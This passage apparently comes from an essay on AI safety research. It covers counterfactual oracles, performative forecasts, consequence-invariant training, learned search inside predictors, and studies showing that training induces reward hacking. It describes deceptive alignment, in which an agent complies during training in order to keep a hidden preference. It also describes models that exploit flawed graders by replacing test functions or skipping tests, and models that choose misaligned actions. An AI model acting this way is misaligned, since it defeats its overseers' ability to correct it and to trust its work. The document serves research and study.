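One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody reads it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke developed this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely capable and some answer would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle first writes down its answer. Then, with a small probability, an erasure occurs, which means that nobody will ever see the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. With $F$ as the quantity in question, $o$ as the answer, $S$ as a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ equal to 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

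$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

The best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns no extra reward, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads it.

The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6 and the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after investors saw it. The network's error fell to zero for unread answers but not for answers that investors read.

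The method also limits what people can ask. The automatic system has to be able to check the answer, so an oracle can't say whether a medical treatment works unless someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then have an incentive to predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

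*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasting the outcome of each possible response separately. In its example, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, because a high probability leads to few cases and a low one leads to many. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whichever the government chooses.

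Giving a forecast for each option keeps the forecasts useful to the person deciding, as long as they affect the outcome only through that person's decision. In a bank run, forecasts also influence thousands of depositors, so a forecast for each possible central bank response would still affect the outcome. Scoring can also distort the forecasts. If developers can check only the forecast for the chosen option, a system may score higher by making an unpredictable option look bad so that no one chooses it.

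### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and his coauthors had already suggested asking their proposed Scientist AI about a world in which its answer has no influence. The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* mainly restricts training instead. Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if no signal in it rewards, ranks or selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. The restriction covers the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the model. Choosing the version with the best live record, as population-based training did in the experiments above, would therefore violate it.

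Their design has four main requirements:

1. The data are fixed before training begins. Developers may add later events, including the effects of the model's own answers, only to the dataset for a new training run.
2. The training objective is lowest only when the model's answers match the probabilities that follow from a chosen prior and the data by Bayes' rule.
3. The model treats a published forecast as an action. It has to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 0.98?", but no training signal passes back through the published number.
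4. Any choice made outside the model, for example between several fixed points, follows explicit criteria that people can audit.

The first requirement does not prevent feedback from one training run to the next. If each new dataset contains the effects of the last model's forecasts, the process resembles the retraining that can drift toward a bank run. The third requirement should help, because the model learns about the influence of forecasts instead of treating it as a fact about banks, but the paper's safety bound applies to a single training run.

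Bengio and colleagues also state the restriction formally. If a swap of possible futures leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, training should treat a model and its swapped counterpart the same way.

In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right each turn. Whatever probability the model announces for a step to the right becomes the true one, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore a fixed point, and a model could steer the number while remaining perfectly accurate. A model that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right can't steer toward +5 from every position, because it would have to favor steps to the right at both −3 and +3, and symmetry requires it to favor opposite directions at those two points. It could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends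 on which symmetries the situation has, and the paper does not analyze how many realistic situations would have.

The training data also need preparation. The design records something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, meaning that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For instance, it records the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward as a 2025 statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ.

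A second model, the Explainer, then proposes unobserved facts that could account for the record, and must always include the possibility that the claim itself is true. The predictor assigns a probability to each, and training adjusts the probabilities to fit the rest of the data. When asked about a bank run, the predictor should therefore give the probability of a run rather than imitate what a newspaper would print. The paper specifies what this preparation must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

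### The 2026 safety bound

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely such training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Designers specify a harmful event, and a guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the probability of that event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise that probability by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers.

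The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random values. Let $C$ be an enrichment factor, a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $C \times R$. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most $C \times R$. If one predictor in a million were dangerous at the start and training multiplied the share by 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

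The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, and the paper argues, but does not prove, that they are. It argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

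Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure probably makes the danger look far less likely than it is. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so a single failure, such as not recognizing flattery as harmful, could produce all 10,000 errors together. In that extreme case, the share would be 1%.

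The argument that $C$ is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects, nothing directly makes training concentrate on dangerous predictors. It could still do so by accident, if some feature that lowers the loss also makes predictors dangerous. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors within one band would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

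The bound also assumes that the ideal Bayesian predictor is itself safe behind the guardrail, and that its prior and data aren't biased toward harmful outcomes. It measures danger by that predictor's beliefs, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The same two unmeasured numbers also cover any learned optimizer inside the network.

The predictor can give one definite probability for each announcement the newspaper might print, but three of those announcements are fixed points, meaning they would come true if printed, so something still has to choose among them. The design leaves that choice to the scaffold, which may pick the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can print the number that comes closest to being one.

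### Answering with a set

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to any such choice because a capable system might learn to bend the selection rule toward outcomes it favors. He also rejects the counterfactual question, since its premise that nobody reads the answer becomes false once somebody does. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. He doesn't try to prevent answers from influencing events, since that influence is often why people ask for them.

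The construction starts with the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, then those that would result from announcing any combination of the numbers collected so far, and so on. The aim is a set $C$ that satisfies

$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \}$$

where $f(C')$ is the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set $C'$. A reader may narrow the answer to any part of it and act on that part, and the resulting probability will still be in the answer. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

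In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are fixed points, meaning each would be accurate if announced. If she gets no answer, the chance is 0.4. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8 and drifts down. A variant that includes every fixed point gives 0.10 to 0.90, a range too wide to be much use to the founder.

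Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designers still have to choose, though only once and in public. His method also requires estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Only the actual announcement leads to an observable outcome. A biased estimate of the other reactions would change the answer, so the rule removes the oracle's discretion only if those estimates are honest.

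### The bank run under each remedy

Suppose depositors at two banks react to a printed forecast according to the formula above. Without a forecast, the chance of a run is 10% at the healthy bank and 50% at the troubled one. For the last row, suppose also that depositors react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it.

| Method | Healthy bank | Troubled bank |
|---|---|---|
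| Selection for low error on live results | Prints 1; run 99% likely | Prints 1; run 99% likely |
| Fitting to records from before any forecasts, or a counterfactual oracle | Prints 0.10; run 9% likely | Prints 0.50; run 52% likely |
| Consequence-invariant predictor with a scaffold that minimizes harm | Prints 0.05; run 5% likely | Prints 0.05; run 5% likely |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | Prints 0.05 to 0.10 | Prints 0.50 to 0.98 |

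The methods in the second row fully restore the premise, because nothing readers do can change the score. However, their forecasts are somewhat wrong whenever people react to them. Here the error is one or two percentage points, but in the experiment with the 26 companies, profits came out 30% higher than a correctly trained oracle would predict.

The scaffold gives the most useful result. It prints a 0.05 probability of a run for a bank that would otherwise have had an even chance of one, and the forecast comes true. But the scaffold chose that forecast for its consequences, so the premise holds for the predictor and not for the whole system. If the scaffold's definition of harm were faulty, the system would have the same reason to exploit gaps in a rule as any other that ranks by consequences. The scaffold still improves on the first row because people can read its criterion and correct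 it.

Predicting an interval avoids both the inaccuracy and the steering, but the interval can be too wide to act on. A prediction of "between 0.50 and 0.98" is a clear warning to a regulator, but it doesn't much help a depositor decide whether to join the queue.

Language models trained on old text belong in the second row, although each new generation also learns from text that earlier models influenced. Their developers could move them to the first row without changing the training objective, by releasing several versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts most often came true.

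## Search that arises inside models trained to predict or imitate

Even a language model trained only on existing text may choose its outputs by a different criterion from the one used in training. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes overemphasizing next-token prediction as a confusion of levels. At the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sensory data, yet people still make plans.

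One premise of the argument about loopholes is that training leaves no other search inside the model. Researchers have examined the internals of several networks trained to predict or imitate, and some of what they found looks like search.

### When training favors an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can perform well either because training tuned its responses in advance or because it searches for a good response to each new case. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play, but chess has so many positions that the best programs search during the game.

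They measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply $P$ bits in total, and that the model has to handle $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring a different response. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

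Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why they expect search to arise in varied environments. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power. It spends $x$ of them on a search algorithm, which supplies $f(x)$ bits in every situation, and divides the rest equally among $N$ kinds of situation. As an invented example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $\sqrt{x}$, so that the best $x$ is $N^2/4$. With 4 kinds of situation, the search should supply 2 of the 251 bits that each one gets. With 40 kinds, it should supply 20 of 35. Few training sets are as varied as text from the internet.

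Training also tends to favor simple solutions, and search can be a compact way to produce complicated behavior. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training might find the general method even if it used only one maze. Predicting people could also lead to search, because people plan. A model that predicts them well has to reason about planning, and it might use the same machinery to choose its own outputs.

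Other factors make search less likely to develop. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all. A network with a fixed number of layers can also do only a limited amount of computation before each output, which favors rules of thumb learned during training. A language model can partly escape this limit by writing down intermediate results.

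### What the search would look for

Training evaluates a model's outputs but not the criterion the model uses to choose them, so the model can end up with any criterion that gives good outputs on the training data. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

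In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. While the button works, an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light. If someone disconnects the button, only the agent that maximizes light has a reason to look for another way to light the lamp. A learned optimizer will therefore seek loopholes in the world only if its criterion concerns a result in the world, such as whether the lamp is lit.

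For a text predictor to perform outcome-directed search, the network would have to represent events outside the text, score some of them above others, and change its output based on those scores. The first is ordinary, since predicting a news story well requires some model of the events it reports. The other two would normally make its predictions worse.

Hubinger and colleagues describe one way a preference about the world could survive training without making the outputs worse. In their example, an agent prefers corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B at once, training changes its preference and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its preference and can go to B in the other three. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires that the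 agent's objective extend across updates to its parameters, that the agent know roughly what training selects for, and that it expect the threat of modification to end.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would favor such an objective, and they think this is most likely where actions have lasting effects from one episode to the next. A predictor trained on a fixed set of documents has no such effects on its training data.

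### Predictors and imitators

The abilities a predictor needs are separate from its preferences. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8,633. Similarly, a model predicting a scientific paper has to work out in advance the results that the scientists got by running the experiment.

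Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. A person makes them without trying, but a model has to predict which ones that person will make. He imagines a mind that hears someone inventing nonsense words and assigns a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". Such a mind could play the speaker convincingly, as an actress might, while being more intelligent than the speaker. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as people do.

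One review of the essay accepts that the training task is prediction but objects that this doesn't settle what the trained model is. The objection seems right, because the examples show that training keeps rewarding improvements beyond human ability, which matters for forecasts of capability, but not that the model has an aim of its own behind the role it plays.

Steven Byrnes makes a related reply in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He argues that people can predict an action without taking it. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed is doing and what he gets for it, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream. Pretraining has no such separation, because if the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He thinks Yudkowsky pictures a mind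 that first forms an expectation and then decides what to do about it, and that the image of an actress behind a mask is misleading for this reason.

The disagreement matters here because a separate preference could affect a model's output if there is a gap between what the model expects and what it does. If Byrnes is right, a pretrained model outputs what it expects the text to contain, with no further step that determines whether it does so. But his point is about the learning rule, which doesn't specify how the network computes its output.

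Byrnes also estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model produces a difficult proof: $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference tuning and 30% after outcome-based reinforcement learning. Measured in bits, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of total improvement, or 95%. But a single bit is enough to choose between two equally likely ways of passing a test, one honest and one not. Later training could therefore add little competence and still determine whether a model uses loopholes. Byrnes himself expects outcome-based training to make models less trustworthy, because it selects for success by any means.

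### Optimization inside small sequence models

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. In 2023, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues reported a simple kind in very small networks in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, a hidden matrix turned each item, a list of numbers $s_t$, into the next. The matrix differed between sequences, so a network had to infer it from the items so far.

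Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that the networks fitted a small linear model $\Phi$ to each sequence as they read it, by reducing the error

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

They proved that a simplified attention layer could carry out one step of gradient descent on this error. They then trained such a layer to predict the next item and found that it had learned almost exactly that step. Standard Transformers with seven layers predicted about as well as seven steps of a more elaborate version of gradient descent. The next item also became easier to read from the network's internal values at later layers, as expected if each layer improves the fit.

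Training on prediction alone therefore produced an optimization process that nobody programmed. The process searches for values of the entries in a small matrix that reduce the error on numbers the network has already seen. It does not forecast what effects a prediction will have.

The learned process did go wrong when von Oswald and colleagues gave the networks unfamiliar regression problems, in which each input came with a label and the next input was unrelated. The networks had learned to use every item to predict the following one, so they also predicted each input from the label before it. This only made their answers less accurate, but it is a small case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe, where a criterion suits the training data but not a new situation.

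### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an outside search program. The network has one output that suggests moves and another that predicts the result of the game. Developers trained the first output to predict how often the outside search had visited each move, so the network imitates a search that ranks moves by their consequences.

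Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the outside search and studied how the network chose moves on its own. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered position into the original and measured how its choice of move changed.

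The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Changing the network's internal values for that square in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average drop was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding two whose importance was obvious. A simple readout of the network's internal values also identified the player's following move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same readout on an untrained network.

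Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network processes more than one possible sequence and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

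Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the network's favored move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The same tests as before showed that the network still represented the winning continuation and that this representation still affected its output. But later layers shifted toward safer play, and in 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

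The network also estimates the player's chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, the network wasn't ranking moves by its own best estimate of their consequences.

This network searches over chess moves, and the closest thing it has to a preferred outcome is winning. Winning lies beyond the next output, so the network comes closer to ranking options by their consequences than the sequence models do. But the only outcomes it considers are board positions, and its preference for winning clearly comes from the search it learned to imitate. The chess case therefore supports the worry about models that imitate planners more than the worry that prediction creates aims from nothing.

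### Planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. The researchers built an approximate copy of parts of the model from 30 million "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it".

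Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the "rabbit" features helped produce earlier words in the line, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

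Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan or because their copy of the model missed some of the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had training beyond pretraining, so the result doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough on its own to produce planning.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) largely settle that point. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base models, which are pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They used a much simpler method. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal state after first lines with each rhyme and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's internal state at a single token near the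 end of a new first line.

Maar and colleagues steered models toward words with a new rhyme. This was usually enough to make the second line of a couplet end in that rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The steering also changed the rest of the line. One model had continued a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

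The researchers also tested whether the earlier words led toward the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, and asked each model to complete the second line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. There was a similar effect in questions with one-word answers, where steering a model toward a different noun could change an earlier "a" to "an".

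These models arguably search over upcoming words, and they seem to select for a likely continuation. Suppressing "rabbit" looks a little like forbidding an action, since the model found another rhyme and rearranged the line to reach it. But it was preserving the rhyme, and a human poet who couldn't use "rabbit" would do the same.

The experiments also show how a forecast can turn into a plan without any separate preference, which is close to what Byrnes describes. During pretraining, guessing a line's last word early helps the model predict the words before it. When the model writes its own line, the same guess shapes the words it produces.

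### From planning text to preferring events

These studies found no preference about events outside the text, the game or the number sequence, but none of them tested for one, so they are weak evidence that a pure predictor lacks such preferences. The better reasons to expect this come from how it is trained.

One reason a model trained to predict or imitate might not develop preferences about outcomes is that nothing in its training rewards them. Bengio and colleagues use this point to support their safety bound. They add that a predictor loses accuracy when it distorts its answers to serve a preference, so training discourages the distortion.

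The reduction in accuracy can be very small, however. If a model assigns a 60% probability to events that happen half the time, its average loss on those events, measured as $-\log p$, rises from 0.693 to 0.714. Training would easily correct this error if it were common. If it occurred in one prediction in a million, the overall loss would rise by about 0.00000002, and if it occurred only in situations missing from the training data, the loss wouldn't rise at all. High accuracy therefore rules out a preference that affects predictions everywhere, but is only weak evidence against one that rarely affects them.

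Such a preference would still need some reason to arise, and the best candidate is that planning machinery doesn't depend on any one target. In the rhyme experiments, researchers swapped in a new target and the model wrote a line to reach it, even when the target was "green," which had nothing to do with the poem. If training has built such machinery to predict people who plan, another part of the network or later training could give it a target that concerns the world.

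The premise that training on a harmless criterion leaves no search inside the model is therefore false. It is still plausible that pretraining on fixed data gives a model no preference of its own about what happens in the world, but no experiment has established this. Even without such a preference, a model can take targets for its search from human text, which is their most obvious source. To predict that text well, it has to represent what the people in it are trying to bring about, and when it continues the text, it continues their plans.

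## Goal-directed characters in language models trained on human text

A language model can write a character who exploits a loophole even if the model has no aim of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, includes an example. The pretrained base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference, which does what she asked but ruins her chances.

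David ranks his options by their consequences, but the model only has to rank continuations by how likely they are, and a man like David is likely to write a lukewarm reference. People often bend rules and write about it, so when a determined character faces an inconvenient rule, the most probable continuation may be a way around it. This is harmless in a story, but if the character is a coding agent and a scaffold runs what the model writes, the scaffold carries out the workaround.

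A "character" here is any author, speaker or agent whose behavior a model reproduces. Writers on language models have distinguished the model from its characters since at least 2022. That year "Simulators", a forum post by the pseudonymous author janus, compared a predictive model to the laws of physics, which have no goals but can give rise to things that do. Jacob Andreas argued the same year that predicting an author's text involves inferring the author's beliefs and intentions. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play.

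Marks and colleagues build on this work. They think pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training (the tuning that turns a base model into a product) refines one of them, the Assistant, which is mainly what users talk to. They cite research that found a direction in models' internal activations separating the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to mark helpful, professional people. If the Assistant is partly based on such people, it may inherit their ways of getting around rules.

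### How one exploit makes another more likely

To continue a transcript well, a model has to infer what sort of character it is about. Suppose that 2% of the possible characters are rule-benders, who exploit an opening half the time, and that the rest exploit one 1% of the time. The chance of an exploit at the first opening is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%. If the character does exploit it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that this is a rule-bender:

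$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

The chance of an exploit at the next opening is then 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.01, or about 26%. The same calculation works for longer histories.

| What the transcript contains so far | Chance that the character is a rule-bender | Chance of an exploit at the next opening |
|---|---|---|
| No openings yet | 2% | 2% |
| One exploit | 51% | 26% |
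| Two exploits | 98% | 49% |
| One exploit, then one opening passed up | 34% | 18% |
| One exploit, then six openings passed up | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The next exploit need not resemble the last one. Suppose that a user catches the agent editing a test and forbids it to edit tests. The edit stays in the transcript as evidence that this character looks for loopholes, and such a character might next change the configuration so that the test is skipped. An observer would see the agent move to the nearest unblocked strategy, although the model has only predicted what a rule-bender would do after a reprimand.

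The chance of a second exploit depends heavily on the starting share of rule-benders. If the prompt describes a scrupulous engineer, so that only one in a thousand possible characters is a rule-bender, a single exploit raises the chance of another to about 3% instead of 26%.

These figures are invented, and a real model doesn't sort its characters into two types. But something like this updating may also happen in training. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which each fine-tuning example is evidence about the character, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given it. They consider the strict version too strong, but the view explains a surprising result. Models trained to put security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in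 both cases, but only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious programmer.

### Training on documents about reward hacking

If a model infers its character from text, reading descriptions of bad behavior might be enough to make it behave badly. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Claude as always hacking its reward when it gets the chance, and the other as never doing so. The researchers continued pretraining several base models on one set or the other, then gave them slightly leading tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. An AI classifier judged whether each response hacked the task, for instance by exaggerating the phone's features.

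In the model called XL, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents in which Claude hacks and fell to 3.5% after the others. In a base model of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The rate did not rise in one of the smaller models and did not fall in another. XL also reasoned about maximizing its reward in 7.3% of responses, up from 0.5%.

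Nothing in this training rewarded a hack, so selection by outcome can't have caused the change. The change is modest, though, and some of the criteria were loose enough that an innocent response could meet them. The researchers also used far more text on the subject than training data would normally contain in one place, about 92 million tokens in the smaller set, and trained on it three times.

A more serious hack was much rarer. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models simple Python problems together with the grading code, which had a flaw that let a submission replace the test function. The models had already received light training that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on the hacking documents tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. More realistic post-training reduced such attempts to about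 zero, but milder effects, such as tailoring political answers to the user's views, sometimes survived.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI in the pretraining data. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behave badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described a situation to each base model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

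| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column is more informative because none of the extra documents covered those situations. There, adding stories of bad AI made no difference, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty, but adding stories of good AI had a large effect. Some of that effect remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on extra stories of good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training,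 which a simple account based on characters doesn't predict.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than finding a loophole. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, but that prediction strongly influences how a model behaves when it acts by continuing text about an AI assistant.

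### Traits from human characters

The characters can also be human. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts to give subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with simulated users who turned rude, and in none with polite users. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. None of the test scenarios came from the stories. In one, the model gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted the model.

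Further experiments tested which characters' traits the Assistant picks up. The researchers wrote stories about two kinds of helper. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. After training on both kinds of story, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' habit in about half of its conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. When a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) made the model dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'. A base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, showed much the same pattern when example dialogues set its manner.

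A rule-bender who is otherwise polite, competent and eager to help may therefore influence an AI assistant more than an obvious crook would. Such people appear in a lot of writing about work. The experiments did not test loophole-seeking directly, and a model could learn to give bad advice after an insult without predicting the advice's effects.

They also complicate Marks and colleagues' account. The stories were responses to requests for fiction, and an honest assistant will write about a saboteur in that setting. By the reasoning that explains the insecure code, the stories should be weak evidence about the Assistant's own character, yet training on 100 of them changed it. The requests didn't mention sabotage, so the model may have treated its appearance as a small clue about the writer. Models may also separate an author from the author's characters less sharply than the theory assumes.

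### Fine-tuning on small hacks

Training a model to exploit loopholes can also affect its behavior more widely. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning on harmless hacks, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) lists their study among several in which reinforcing certain hacks led to worse behavior. The paper also cites the study as an example of "toyish and unrealistic" work.

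EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured how far the effects of such training spread within coding. The nonprofit research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their graders. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did in fewer than 5%.

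The two models had learned to exploit a grader about equally well, but they differed in whether they did it unasked. One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS learned the examples as its default behavior, while Qwen learned them as something it can do on request. EleutherAI did not test this, and differences in the models' earlier training could explain the gap just as well.

Reinforcement learning can also spread the habit of exploiting loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks with flawed graders. The models learned to exploit the graders, then exploited held-out tasks with a different structure. One often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but it did not become a villain like the models in the insecure-code experiments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production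 RL* found some flagrant misbehavior after similar training, but not consistently across runs. Learning to exploit one kind of loophole thus seems to lead to exploiting others more reliably than it leads to general malice. That would make sense if the model infers a character who cuts corners, since most people who cut corners don't want to hurt anyone.

### How a character differs from a system trained on outcomes

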